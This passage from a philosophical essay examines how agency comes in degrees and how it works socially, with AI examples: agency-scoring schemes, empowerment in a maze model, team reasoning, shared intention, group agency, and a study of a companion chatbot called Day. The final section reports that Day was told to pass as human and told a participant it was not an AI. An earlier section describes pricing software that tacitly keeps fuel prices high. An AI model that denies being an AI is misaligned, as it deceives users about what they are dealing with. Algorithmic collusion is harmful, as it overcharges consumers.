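| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the scores, and doing so would be a bad idea because the ranking depends on how much weight generality gets. In the last column, the car is one point ahead of Claude. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. Under Dung's rule, three of the six pairs can't be ranked: AlphaGo and ChatGPT, ChatGPT and the car, and Claude and the car.

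Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT an efficacy score of 2 because it can influence what people think and decide, whereas Dung gives a text-only model no efficacy. They disagree about whether an effect counts if it depends on someone else's choice. It would be strange to say that a general who won a battle by giving orders had no effect because her soldiers did the fighting. But soldiers are obliged to obey her, while a chatbot's user can ignore its advice, so the same score shouldn't cover every influence through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold that something that can't influence its environment is not an agent, whereas for Dung a system with no efficacy can be one.

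Dung has no dimension for generality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have none for acting for reasons. This difference partly reflects their purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help people govern AI, and a system that can do many kinds of work may cause harm in many places. But generality doesn't seem to be part of agency as philosophers understand it. A carpenter who knows only carpentry is no less an agent than a neighbour who has many skills.

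Bent (2025) avoids some of these arguments by grading "agenticness" instead of agency. Bent rates any system that meets three minimum requirements for an agent as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, learning, autonomy, and "temporal coherence", the ability to keep track of the state of things over time. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interaction and goals. It is at the intermediate level for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and remembers where its charger is, and for autonomy, which for Bent includes coping with errors and unexpected situations. Learning is its weakest dimension because it never gets better at cleaning.

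The new word makes it clear that a high score doesn't imply intentions or moral responsibility, but Bent still needs a line between agents and everything else. Suppose an assistant keeps all its notes in a file that its owner deletes every evening. During the day it may have an intermediate level of temporal coherence. If the owner starts deleting the file after every request, the assistant no longer keeps the record between interactions that Bent requires. It therefore no longer belongs on the scale, even though its goals and how it handles errors haven't changed.

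### Single scales of autonomy

Even operational independence may be too complicated for one scale. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object that linear levels of autonomy treat several different things as one. A robot may need no help on an orderly factory floor but constant help in a crowded street. It may also navigate on its own but depend on people to choose its destination. They want instead to define an agent as something whose actions come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and can be explained by those states.

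The last part is a doubtful condition on agency. Nobody can yet trace most human actions to particular brain states, and a person isn't less of an agent because observers find her hard to explain. But the objection to single scales is good, because a level is informative only with a description of the task, the surroundings and the kind of help available.

A scale could also apply to individual tasks instead of whole systems. For example, a laboratory could record the share of research tasks that its AI model leads. This would avoid part of Wilson and colleagues' objection, because the same model can lead one task and assist with another.

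But a rise in that share wouldn't show how much the model's abilities had changed. Suppose the laboratory has 100 tasks and its model can lead 30 of them in spring, but managers let it lead only 10. If they let it lead the other 20 by autumn, the share rises from 10% to 30% without any change in the model. Bent mentions a proposal to use one word for what a system can do with little supervision and another for what its user has authorised it to do.

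The result would also depend on who made the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, for example by treating a confident progress report as proof that the other model was in charge. It might also apply the criteria more consistently than a group of busy researchers would. People could rate a sample of the same work to check for both effects. If the bias stayed constant, a rise in the ratings would still be informative even though each figure was wrong. But if a laboratory always used its newest model as the rater, the bias could change with each new model.

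### What it is that varies

Some numbers that look like degrees of agency are degrees of evidence for it. When Orseau and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.999 that a moving triangle is an agent, the number measures how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion, not how much agency the triangle has. Similarly, someone can be 70% sure that a coin is counterfeit, even though the coin must be either counterfeit or genuine.

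Other apparent degrees come from counting capacities that a system either has or lacks. Longin's scale works this way, and so does part of Dung's, since a system either starts by itself or waits for a prompt. Someone who meets four of five conditions has more of the listed capacities, but whether she has more agency depends on which capacities the list's author chose. Planning itself varies by degree, because one system can plan an hour ahead, another a week ahead, and others any length of time in between.

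Dung leaves open whether the five dimensions describe what agency is or are just a useful way to compare systems. On the second view, whether to include efficacy depends on what the comparison is for, not on whether efficacy is truly part of agency. A regulator has good reason to care about efficacy, but a philosopher who wants to know whether a paralysed patient can act for reasons does not.

Dung objects to rival accounts on the grounds that if nearly every AI system is an agent and agency has no degrees, we learn very little about a system by calling it an agent. The same objection applies to Russell and Norvig's account, because their basic definition puts a thermostat, a Go program and a language-model agent in the same class without distinguishing between them. A defender can reply that membership of a class may be a yes-or-no matter even when its members differ in degree. For example,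 people aged twenty and sixty are equally adults in law, despite the difference in their ages.

Wilson and colleagues show how the model can provide such quantities. They describe a mouse in a T-shaped maze as a partially observable Markov decision process. One arm of the maze has cheese and the other gives a shock, with equal chances of either arrangement, and a cue in the stem shows which is which. If the mouse enters an arm, it is stuck there and goes on getting whatever it found. They measure its empowerment over its next observation, calculated here from the mouse's own beliefs:

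- At the start, going left and going right look the same to the mouse, since each gives cheese half the time. It has only two options with different expected results, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- After it has visited the cue, it expects cheese from one arm, a shock from the other and the cue again if it stays. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.
- Once it is in an arm, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

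Wilson and colleagues distinguish low, intermediate and high agency. This refutes the claim that the AI model can only classify a system as an agent or not, because all three values come from within the model. Goal-directedness and plasticity, which other researchers have defined in similar terms, also vary between systems.

But empowerment in the maze is a poor measure of how much of an agent the mouse is. It describes the mouse's situation at one moment, so it rises when the mouse reads the cue and drops to zero when the mouse gets its cheese, even though the mouse has just achieved its goal. It also depends on what the modeller counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, which records position as well as cheese and shocks, each action has a different result from the beginning, so empowerment is at its maximum before the mouse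 has learned anything.

The model therefore allows for degrees, but it provides many quantities without specifying which of them is the degree of agency. A system can also score high on one and low on another. The simple thermostat, for example, gets the best possible return in its room but has no plasticity there.

Wilson and colleagues also discuss actual empowerment, which counts only what an agent might do given its preferences. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could kick it anywhere, but he wants to score, so his actual empowerment is much lower than it would be if every possible kick counted. Similarly, a judge who would never take a bribe has no actual empowerment over whether she takes one. Frankfurt and Bratman could regard her refusal as a clear case of self-governance, since she acts on a commitment she fully endorses. Actual empowerment therefore can't measure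 how far she governs herself, because it falls as her commitment becomes firmer.

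## Acting with others and answering to them

A judge who refuses a bribe is dealing with the person who offered it and with others who could demand an explanation and remove her from her post if she took it. So far, the perception, action and goal model has described one agent at a time, but AI researchers have two ways of adding other agents to it.

### Other agents as surroundings or as players

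The simpler way to model other agents is to treat them as part of the environment. If drivers at a junction give way 90% of the time, a modeller can include this in the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), as they would the chance of ice on the road.

The alternative is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has these parts:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- S, the set of states;
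- A₁, …, Aₙ, the sets of actions open to each player;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability of the next state given what all the players do;
- R₁, …, Rₙ, a reward function for each player, which can depend on everyone's actions;
- γ, the discount factor.

With one player, this is an ordinary decision process. With several, each player's expected return depends on everyone's policies, so the best policy for one player may depend on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for equilibria, combinations of policies in which no player could do better by changing only her own.

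If player 2 follows a fixed policy π₂, we can turn the game back into a decision process for player 1:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The sum is over all of player 2's actions. Player 1's rewards average out in the same way, so she can choose her actions as if player 2 were an inanimate part of the environment. This stops working if player 2 learns. A driver who always pushes in may teach the regulars at the junction to give way, and the transition probabilities then change because of her own policy. A modeller can deal with this by putting the other drivers' memories into the state, but the environment then contains most of what made those drivers agents.

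A stochastic game can also include messages as actions and observations, so it can represent what Wooldridge and Jennings call social ability. It is less clear whether such a game can explain how people manage to act together.

### The Hi-Lo game

Suppose two people who can't communicate must each choose Hi or Lo. If both choose Hi, they get 2 each. If both choose Lo, they get 1 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. It seems obvious that they should choose Hi, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the idea that each player picks the best action for herself.

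If one player thinks the other will choose Hi with probability p, then choosing Hi is worth 2p to her on average and choosing Lo is worth 1 − p, so Hi is better only if p is above 1/3. To estimate p, she has to consider what he expects of her, because he too should choose Hi only if he thinks the probability that she will is above 1/3. The game has one equilibrium in which both choose Hi and another in which both choose Lo.

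Learning from experience doesn't always help. Suppose two robots play repeatedly, and each starts with a record in which the other chose Hi three times out of ten. Each estimates p, the probability that the other will choose Hi, at 0.3, which makes Hi worth 0.6 and Lo worth 0.7. They both choose Lo, the estimate falls to 3/11, and they never choose Hi again. Nor does it help if each robot cares about the other and values their total winnings. The payoffs double to 4, 2 and 0, so Hi is still better only when p is above 1/3.

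A player who has no idea what to expect could set p at 1/2, and Hi would then be worth twice as much as Lo. This gives the right answer, but only by treating the other player as if he chose by tossing a coin. If she thinks he reasons as she does, she doesn't really expect him to be equally likely to choose either option. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988 that rational players prefer an equilibrium that is better for everyone. This principle also gives the right answer, but a player has a reason to follow it only if she expects the other player to follow it too.

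The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different kind of reasoning, called team reasoning:

1. The player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?"
2. She compares the four combinations of choices and finds that both choosing Hi is best for the two of them.
3. She does her part, which is to choose Hi.

She can see which combination is best without predicting the other player's choice, but she may still need to know whether he is likely to reason in the same way. Bacharach allowed for people who fail to see a problem as one for "us". Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise chooses Lo. If team members choose Hi, the players average 2ω² + (1 − ω)² each. If team members choose Lo, everyone does, and the players get 1 each. Hi is the better plan only if ω is above 2/3. It gives each player an average of 1.63 when ω is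 0.9 and 0.75 when ω is 0.5.

Team reasoning fits the AI model's existing mathematics if we treat the pair as one agent with four possible actions and a single reward. This agent's best action is for both players to choose Hi. Engineers often treat a group of robots they train together in much the same way. The stochastic game had two agents, however, so team reasoning changes what counts as an agent. The model has no rule for when to make this change, just as it had no rule for whether a robot's motor is part of the robot. But here the players themselves decide whether to think of the two of them as one agent, and their choices depend on that decision.

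### Three accounts of shared intention

Two people can both choose Hi without intending to do anything together. A shared intention is the state that makes the difference between several agents doing something together and merely acting side by side. Suppose Ruth and Omar are painting opposite sides of a fence. They may have agreed to paint it together, or they may have happened to start on the same morning and are keeping out of each other's way. For an hour or two, an observer might see the same brush strokes in both cases.

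Bratman extends his account of individual planning to cases like this. On his view, Ruth and Omar share an intention to paint the fence if, roughly:

- each intends that they paint it;
- each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention, and by plans that fit together;
- each is ready to adjust to what the other does;
- all of this is out in the open between them.

If Ruth is determined to paint the whole fence green and Omar to paint it white, their plans don't fit together. The condition about the other's intention excludes a gangster who intends that he and a rival go to New York together but plans to take the rival there in the boot of his car.

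David Velleman questioned the condition that each intends that *they* paint the fence. An intention is supposed to settle what someone will do, and Ruth can't settle what Omar will do. Bratman replies that Ruth can intend that they paint the fence if she has good reason to predict that Omar will join in once he knows what she intends. That seems right when Omar is keen. But if each is waiting to see whether the other is serious, they are in much the same position as the players in Hi-Lo.

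Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman's account leaves out what Ruth and Omar owe each other. On her view, they have made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. If Omar wanders off halfway through without a word, Ruth is entitled to complain, but she wouldn't be if he had only been painting alongside her. However, people sometimes seem to do things together without any such obligation. Two strangers at a bus stop might start singing a duet on the clear understanding that either can stop at any moment. Gilbert could say that even they owe each other some small acknowledgement before stopping, but this sounds more like good manners than part of what it is to sing a duet.

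John Searle holds that Ruth has a special "we-intention", whose content is that *we* are painting the fence. He denies that we can break it down into intentions of the form "I intend" plus beliefs about the other person. He also thinks it exists entirely in Ruth's own mind, so she could have it even if Omar were a hallucination. This makes it hard to see how a we-intention could explain what she and Omar share. Ruth could have one while Omar was only painting his own side, and they would still not be painting the fence together. Searle could require both of them to have we-intentions and to know about each other's, but then those connections between them would explain much of what they share.

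The AI model can represent much of Bratman's account, because a policy covers what people would do if things went wrong. If Omar runs out of paint, Ruth will probably give him some if they are painting together, but may not otherwise. Gilbert's entitlement to complain is harder to find in a policy, because people can complain without being entitled to, or say nothing when they are.

### Groups that might be agents themselves

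Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in addition to their members. They base part of their argument on a problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three trustees of a charity agree that it should replace the roof of its hall if and only if the roof is unsafe and the charity can afford a new one.

| | Is the roof unsafe? | Can the charity afford a new one? | Should it replace the roof? |
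|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee is consistent, but majorities believe that the roof is unsafe, that the charity can afford a new one, and that the charity should not replace the roof. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other ways of voting have similar problems. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it must accept any consistent opinions the members might have, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way from their opinions on that question alone.

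The trustees could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever conclusion follows. The charity would then replace the roof, although two of its three trustees oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that, to stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so its views are not just its members' views added up. They count a group as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has motives, and can act on both. The charity also fits the AI model, since it receives surveyors' reports, spends money, and succeeds if the hall stays open.

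But a group can reach a result that most of its members reject without being an agent in addition to them. A spreadsheet that combined the votes on the two reasons would also give the answer "replace", and a spreadsheet isn't an agent. List and Pettit have a better case when the trustees notice that this year's decision conflicts with last year's and change one of them, because the charity is then correcting itself. It does so only through its trustees, but if an agent can be made of cells, it isn't obvious why it couldn't be made of people.

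Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply a stricter test, the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity). They think a group could meet these conditions without contradiction, but doubt that many groups do. They think networks of software agents fail because designers supply the boundaries and goals of both the agents and the network. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation of birds, a convincing flock forms when each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre. Such a flock may be an individual and seems to drive its own movement, but Stapleton and Froese can't see how it could have norms. The flock exists only while the birds follow the rules, so it is never in a bad state from which it could recover.

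This may be too quick, because starlings bunch together when a falcon attacks, so a flock can become tighter or looser without ceasing to exist. But the bunching seems to protect each starling, and it may keep the flock together only as a side effect. Stapleton and Froese find colonies of ants, bees and termites more plausible as agents. A colony's members divide up the work and can't survive alone, and chemical markers determine which insects belong. The insects' behavior also affects the colony's food supply and temperature, which in turn affect their behavior.

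In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) uses the same three conditions and concludes that some human groups can meet them. A group isn't alive, but its members can create and maintain its norms by talking to one another. Tomczyk discusses John Mingers's objection that a living cell produces its own parts, whereas a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating communications rather than people as a group's parts, since one communication leads to another. Mingers thought this didn't explain how communications arise from the people who make them.

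There may be another reply to Mingers. The charity doesn't produce people, but it produces trustees by electing them, and it would collapse if it stopped recruiting members and raising money. In this respect, it is more like an organism than the parcel robot was, since charging never replaced the robot's worn wheels.

Tomczyk's example of a queue, which comes from Dave Elder-Vass, is less convincing. A queue can make people wait their turn, which no one in it could do alone, and Tomczyk says the queue itself produces this norm. But most people already know the norm when they join a queue, so it seems to come from the society around them. Tomczyk accepts that it is hard to attribute a goal to a queue, and uses the example mainly to show that a group can influence its members.

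Whether a group is an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues say a kitten isn't acting when its mother pulls it close. Tomczyk cites Fred Cummins's reply that if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it and the family meets all three conditions for agency.

### Needing others in order to be an agent

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that living or acting with others is part of what makes an individual an agent. According to a report on a colloquium by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO (2026), philosophers typically understand agents as members of moral and political communities, while most people who talk about AI agents do not.

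One thing can depend on another causally or constitutively. A loaf of bread depends causally on a baker, but it can still exist after the baker has died. A debt depends constitutively on a creditor, because owing money partly consists in there being someone to owe it to. Human agents clearly depend causally on other people, since a baby left alone would die. The stronger claim is that agency depends on others constitutively, as a debt depends on a creditor.

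Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo's theory of participatory sense-making (2007) might seem to support this. They argue that when two people interact, they can make sense of things in ways that neither could alone, and that the interaction can continue without either of them intending it to. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Both want to get past, but their attempts keep them facing each other.

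An experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) shows how an interaction can produce a result that its participants don't achieve separately. Two blindfolded people in different places each moved a cursor along the same line and felt a tap on the finger whenever it met the other person's cursor, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that copied the other cursor's movements at a fixed distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. About two thirds of the clicks were correct, and fewer than a quarter were on the shadow, but someone who met the shadow was about as likely to click as someone who met the real cursor. The difference arose because the real cursors met more often. When the two cursors touched, both people felt it and turned back, so they met again, but someone whose shadow was touched felt nothing and moved on.

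A stochastic game can represent these examples. If both people in the corridor always change sides when they are blocked, they will never get past each other. If each changes sides with probability 1/2, they have an even chance of getting past at every attempt. Always changing sides works against someone who stands still, so the failure depends on both policies, and the AI model can represent this effect of their interaction. But such examples don't show that agency depends on interaction. De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction as one between autonomous agents, and say that it must not destroy the participants' autonomy, so their theory assumes that there are agents to take part.

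On Andrea Westlund's account of relational autonomy, someone governs herself only if she is disposed to answer for her commitments when other people challenge them. This would help settle the case of the woman who organises her life around never refusing her mother anything. She may govern herself, however obedient she is, if she can take a friend's criticism seriously and explain why she lives this way, but not if she can only repeat that her mother wants it.

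Westlund's condition doesn't require anyone else to be present, because a person can have a disposition she never gets a chance to use. It also allows that some challenges don't deserve an answer. But a very private woman might think through every objection by herself and refuse to discuss her life even with her closest friends. It seems odd to say she governs herself less than someone who enjoys an argument. Westlund could count her willingness to consider objections as a kind of answerability, but then it would be less clear what makes answerability relational.

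### Asking for reasons

Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, describes a broader kind of answerability by comparing a dog that chases someone with a person who does the same. The dog may have reasons, but it isn't aware of them as reasons, so there is no point in asking it to justify itself. We expect the person to have a plausible reason, and to stop if there isn't one. Ferrero treats this as a feature of "full-blooded agency", the kind typical of human beings, and thinks its social side is constitutive of how we explain people's actions, justify them and hold people accountable. This is a weaker claim than saying all agency is social, since a dog chasing a ball is still doing something.

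An agent is answerable when it can give reasons for its actions and others are entitled to demand them. The perception, action and goal model can represent the ability to give reasons, at least from the outside. Under a suitable policy, an agent can give a reason when someone asks "Why?" and change course after a good objection.

A person can be answerable because of the position they hold. Suppose a charity's treasurer and a volunteer do the same bookkeeping in the same way, and would respond identically to any question. If £500 goes missing, only the treasurer has to answer to the members for it, because the charity's rules give her that duty. A modeller could add a penalty to her reward function, but that wouldn't represent the duty. A parking fine can cost the same as a parking fee, but only someone who gets the fine has done something wrong. To represent the duty, the modeller would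 have to describe the rules that people in the community accept, which aren't part of either bookkeeper's policy.

### An infant, an octopus and a castaway

The case of infants helps show how far agency depends on others. Starting in the 1960s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to the ankles of infants two or three months old, who soon learned to kick more because kicking made the mobile move. Infants this young cannot give reasons for what they do. If every kind of agency required answerability, they would not be agents, even though they adjust their kicking to what it achieves. It is more plausible that they are agents who lack full-blooded agency and will acquire it later. Parents often ask small children why they did something before the children can answer, and this may be part of how children learn to have answers. That would show that full-blooded agency depends causally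 on other people, but not that it consists partly in answering to them.

An octopus has even less to do with others. Its mother usually dies around the time the eggs hatch, and it spends most of its life alone, hunting, opening shells and looking for places to hide. It needed parents to exist, but its hunting doesn't even partly consist in a relation to another octopus. It seems to be an agent on any account that allows animals to be agents.

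The castaway is a sailor who has lived alone on an island for twenty years. She rations her water, plans for the dry season, and has never opened a dead friend's letters, because she promised him she wouldn't. She plainly acts for reasons, although nobody is there to ask for them. So full-blooded agency doesn't require other people to be present. A defender of the social view can reply that she learned to reason from other people and could still explain her reasons if a ship arrived.

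To test whether the sailor's past is part of what makes her an agent or only a cause of her abilities, suppose that an exact duplicate of her forms by chance on the next island, as in a thought experiment of Donald Davidson's. The duplicate has never met anyone, but it rations its water just as carefully. If the duplicate is an agent, the sailor's years among people were only a cause of her abilities. Davidson would have denied that the duplicate thinks at all, because its words have no history of use that could give them meaning. As Tomczyk explains, he also held that anyone who thinks must take part in exchanging meanings with others. If he was right, intentional agency depends constitutively on others, but this conclusion is only as secure as his theory of meaning. Without that theory, it is hard to see why the sailor should count as acting and the duplicate should not, when they do the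 same things with the same skill.

However, the duplicate can't keep or break a promise about the letters, because it never made one, though it may seem to remember doing so. Promising, marrying and resigning by their nature depend on other people. This gives the social view a narrower but more secure conclusion, that many human actions require other people even if acting in general does not.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go much further. They argue that agency emerges from social interactions and is not a property of an individual, and that whether something has it can vary with the observer or the legal context. This fits being a treasurer, but not an octopus, which hunts whether or not anyone considers it an agent. They also warn that companies could benefit from persuading people that AI models are agents, because this could shift blame from the companies to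 the models. That warning doesn't depend on their account of agency. A dog is an agent on many accounts, but its owner may still have to pay for the damage it does.

### Artificial social agency

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks artificial systems can be agents without having minds. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a Floridi lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, summarises the view that AI systems act effectively and have serious consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". In 2025, Floridi proposed the terms "artificial agency" and "artificial social agency". *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) explains that they refer to the individual and social forms of a new kind of agency, which differs from the purposefulness of living things, mechanical determinism and human intention.

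Campedelli builds on this with a separate account, in which the agency of AI systems has computational, social and legal dimensions. The social dimension is a system's capacity to influence its environment and the networks of relationships it belongs to, and requires no consciousness or intention. The legal dimension concerns whether a system could have rights, duties and responsibilities. Campedelli notes that AI systems currently have no legal personhood.

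One of Campedelli's examples is pricing software in Germany's petrol market, which learned to keep prices high without anyone explicitly intending it. A simple stochastic game shows how this could happen. Suppose two petrol stations each set a high or low price every day. They earn 3 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. If only one is low, that station earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each station's program keeps its price high until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, never cutting is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while cutting today is worth 4 + 9 = 13. So neither program cuts its price, and drivers pay more.

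These programs have social agency in Campedelli's sense, because each one's behaviour affects what the other does. But they don't need a shared intention in Bratman's sense, since neither has to intend that they keep prices high together. Two managers who agreed on the same prices could have to defend themselves in court. Campedelli warns of a "liability gap" with the programs, in which it becomes difficult to trace responsibility to any user, owner or programmer. Social agency in Campedelli's sense therefore requires much less than it does in Ferrero's account, where taking part in society includes being accountable to others.

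### Conversations with a chatbot called Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied how people perceive agency when they talk to a chatbot over several weeks. They built a companion called Day and recruited 22 adults, with an average age of 24. The participants knew Day was a chatbot, although it was instructed to present itself as human. On average, they had about nine conversations over 26 days. Before each conversation, one language model read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a profile and a list of goals, which another model used to write Day's replies.

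Day followed one of two strategies without the participants' knowledge. In "vertical" mode, it kept asking about one subject in depth, even if the person tried to avoid it. In "horizontal" mode, it changed the subject often and said it was bored. The researchers switched modes on fixed dates, so 18 of the participants experienced both. In an interview afterwards, each participant went through their own conversations, read extracts from other people's, and finally saw the profile, memories, strategies and goals behind Day's replies.

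Half of the participants said that the chatbot, Day, sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Twelve followed its suggestions, including one who went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it. Participants also steered the conversations by changing the subject, questioning Day instead of answering, or ending the exchange. Yun and colleagues conclude that the person and the chatbot constructed agency together, turn by turn.

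The interviews are good evidence that control of a conversation can pass back and forth, as it would in a two-player stochastic game, but they are weaker evidence about agency. Yun and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks into categories that already included the AI's intentions and actions, so the study could show how people perceived Day's agency but couldn't test whether it had any. They also had no other chatbot to compare with Day, and they acknowledge that taking part in a study probably made people more alert to questions of control.

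Learning about the strategies changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations. One had thought Day stopped asking deep questions because it had learned they were unwelcome, but Day was in horizontal mode and would not have asked them anyway. This is the same mistake as taking a fixed thermostat for one that learns, and the participant could have discovered the mistake by welcoming deep questions and seeing whether Day's behaviour changed. But 16 participants still gave Day credit for adapting to them, and some still said it "wanted depth". One thought the explanation didn't matter, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it.

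Day could also respond to questions about itself, but this didn't make it answerable. When one participant asked how an AI could have eaten pizza, it replied that it wasn't an AI and asked if she was feeling all right. Several participants objected to false claims of this kind. The researchers, not Day, had to justify these claims. They did so first to an ethics committee and then to the participants, explaining to them at the end of the study why they had told Day to pass as human.
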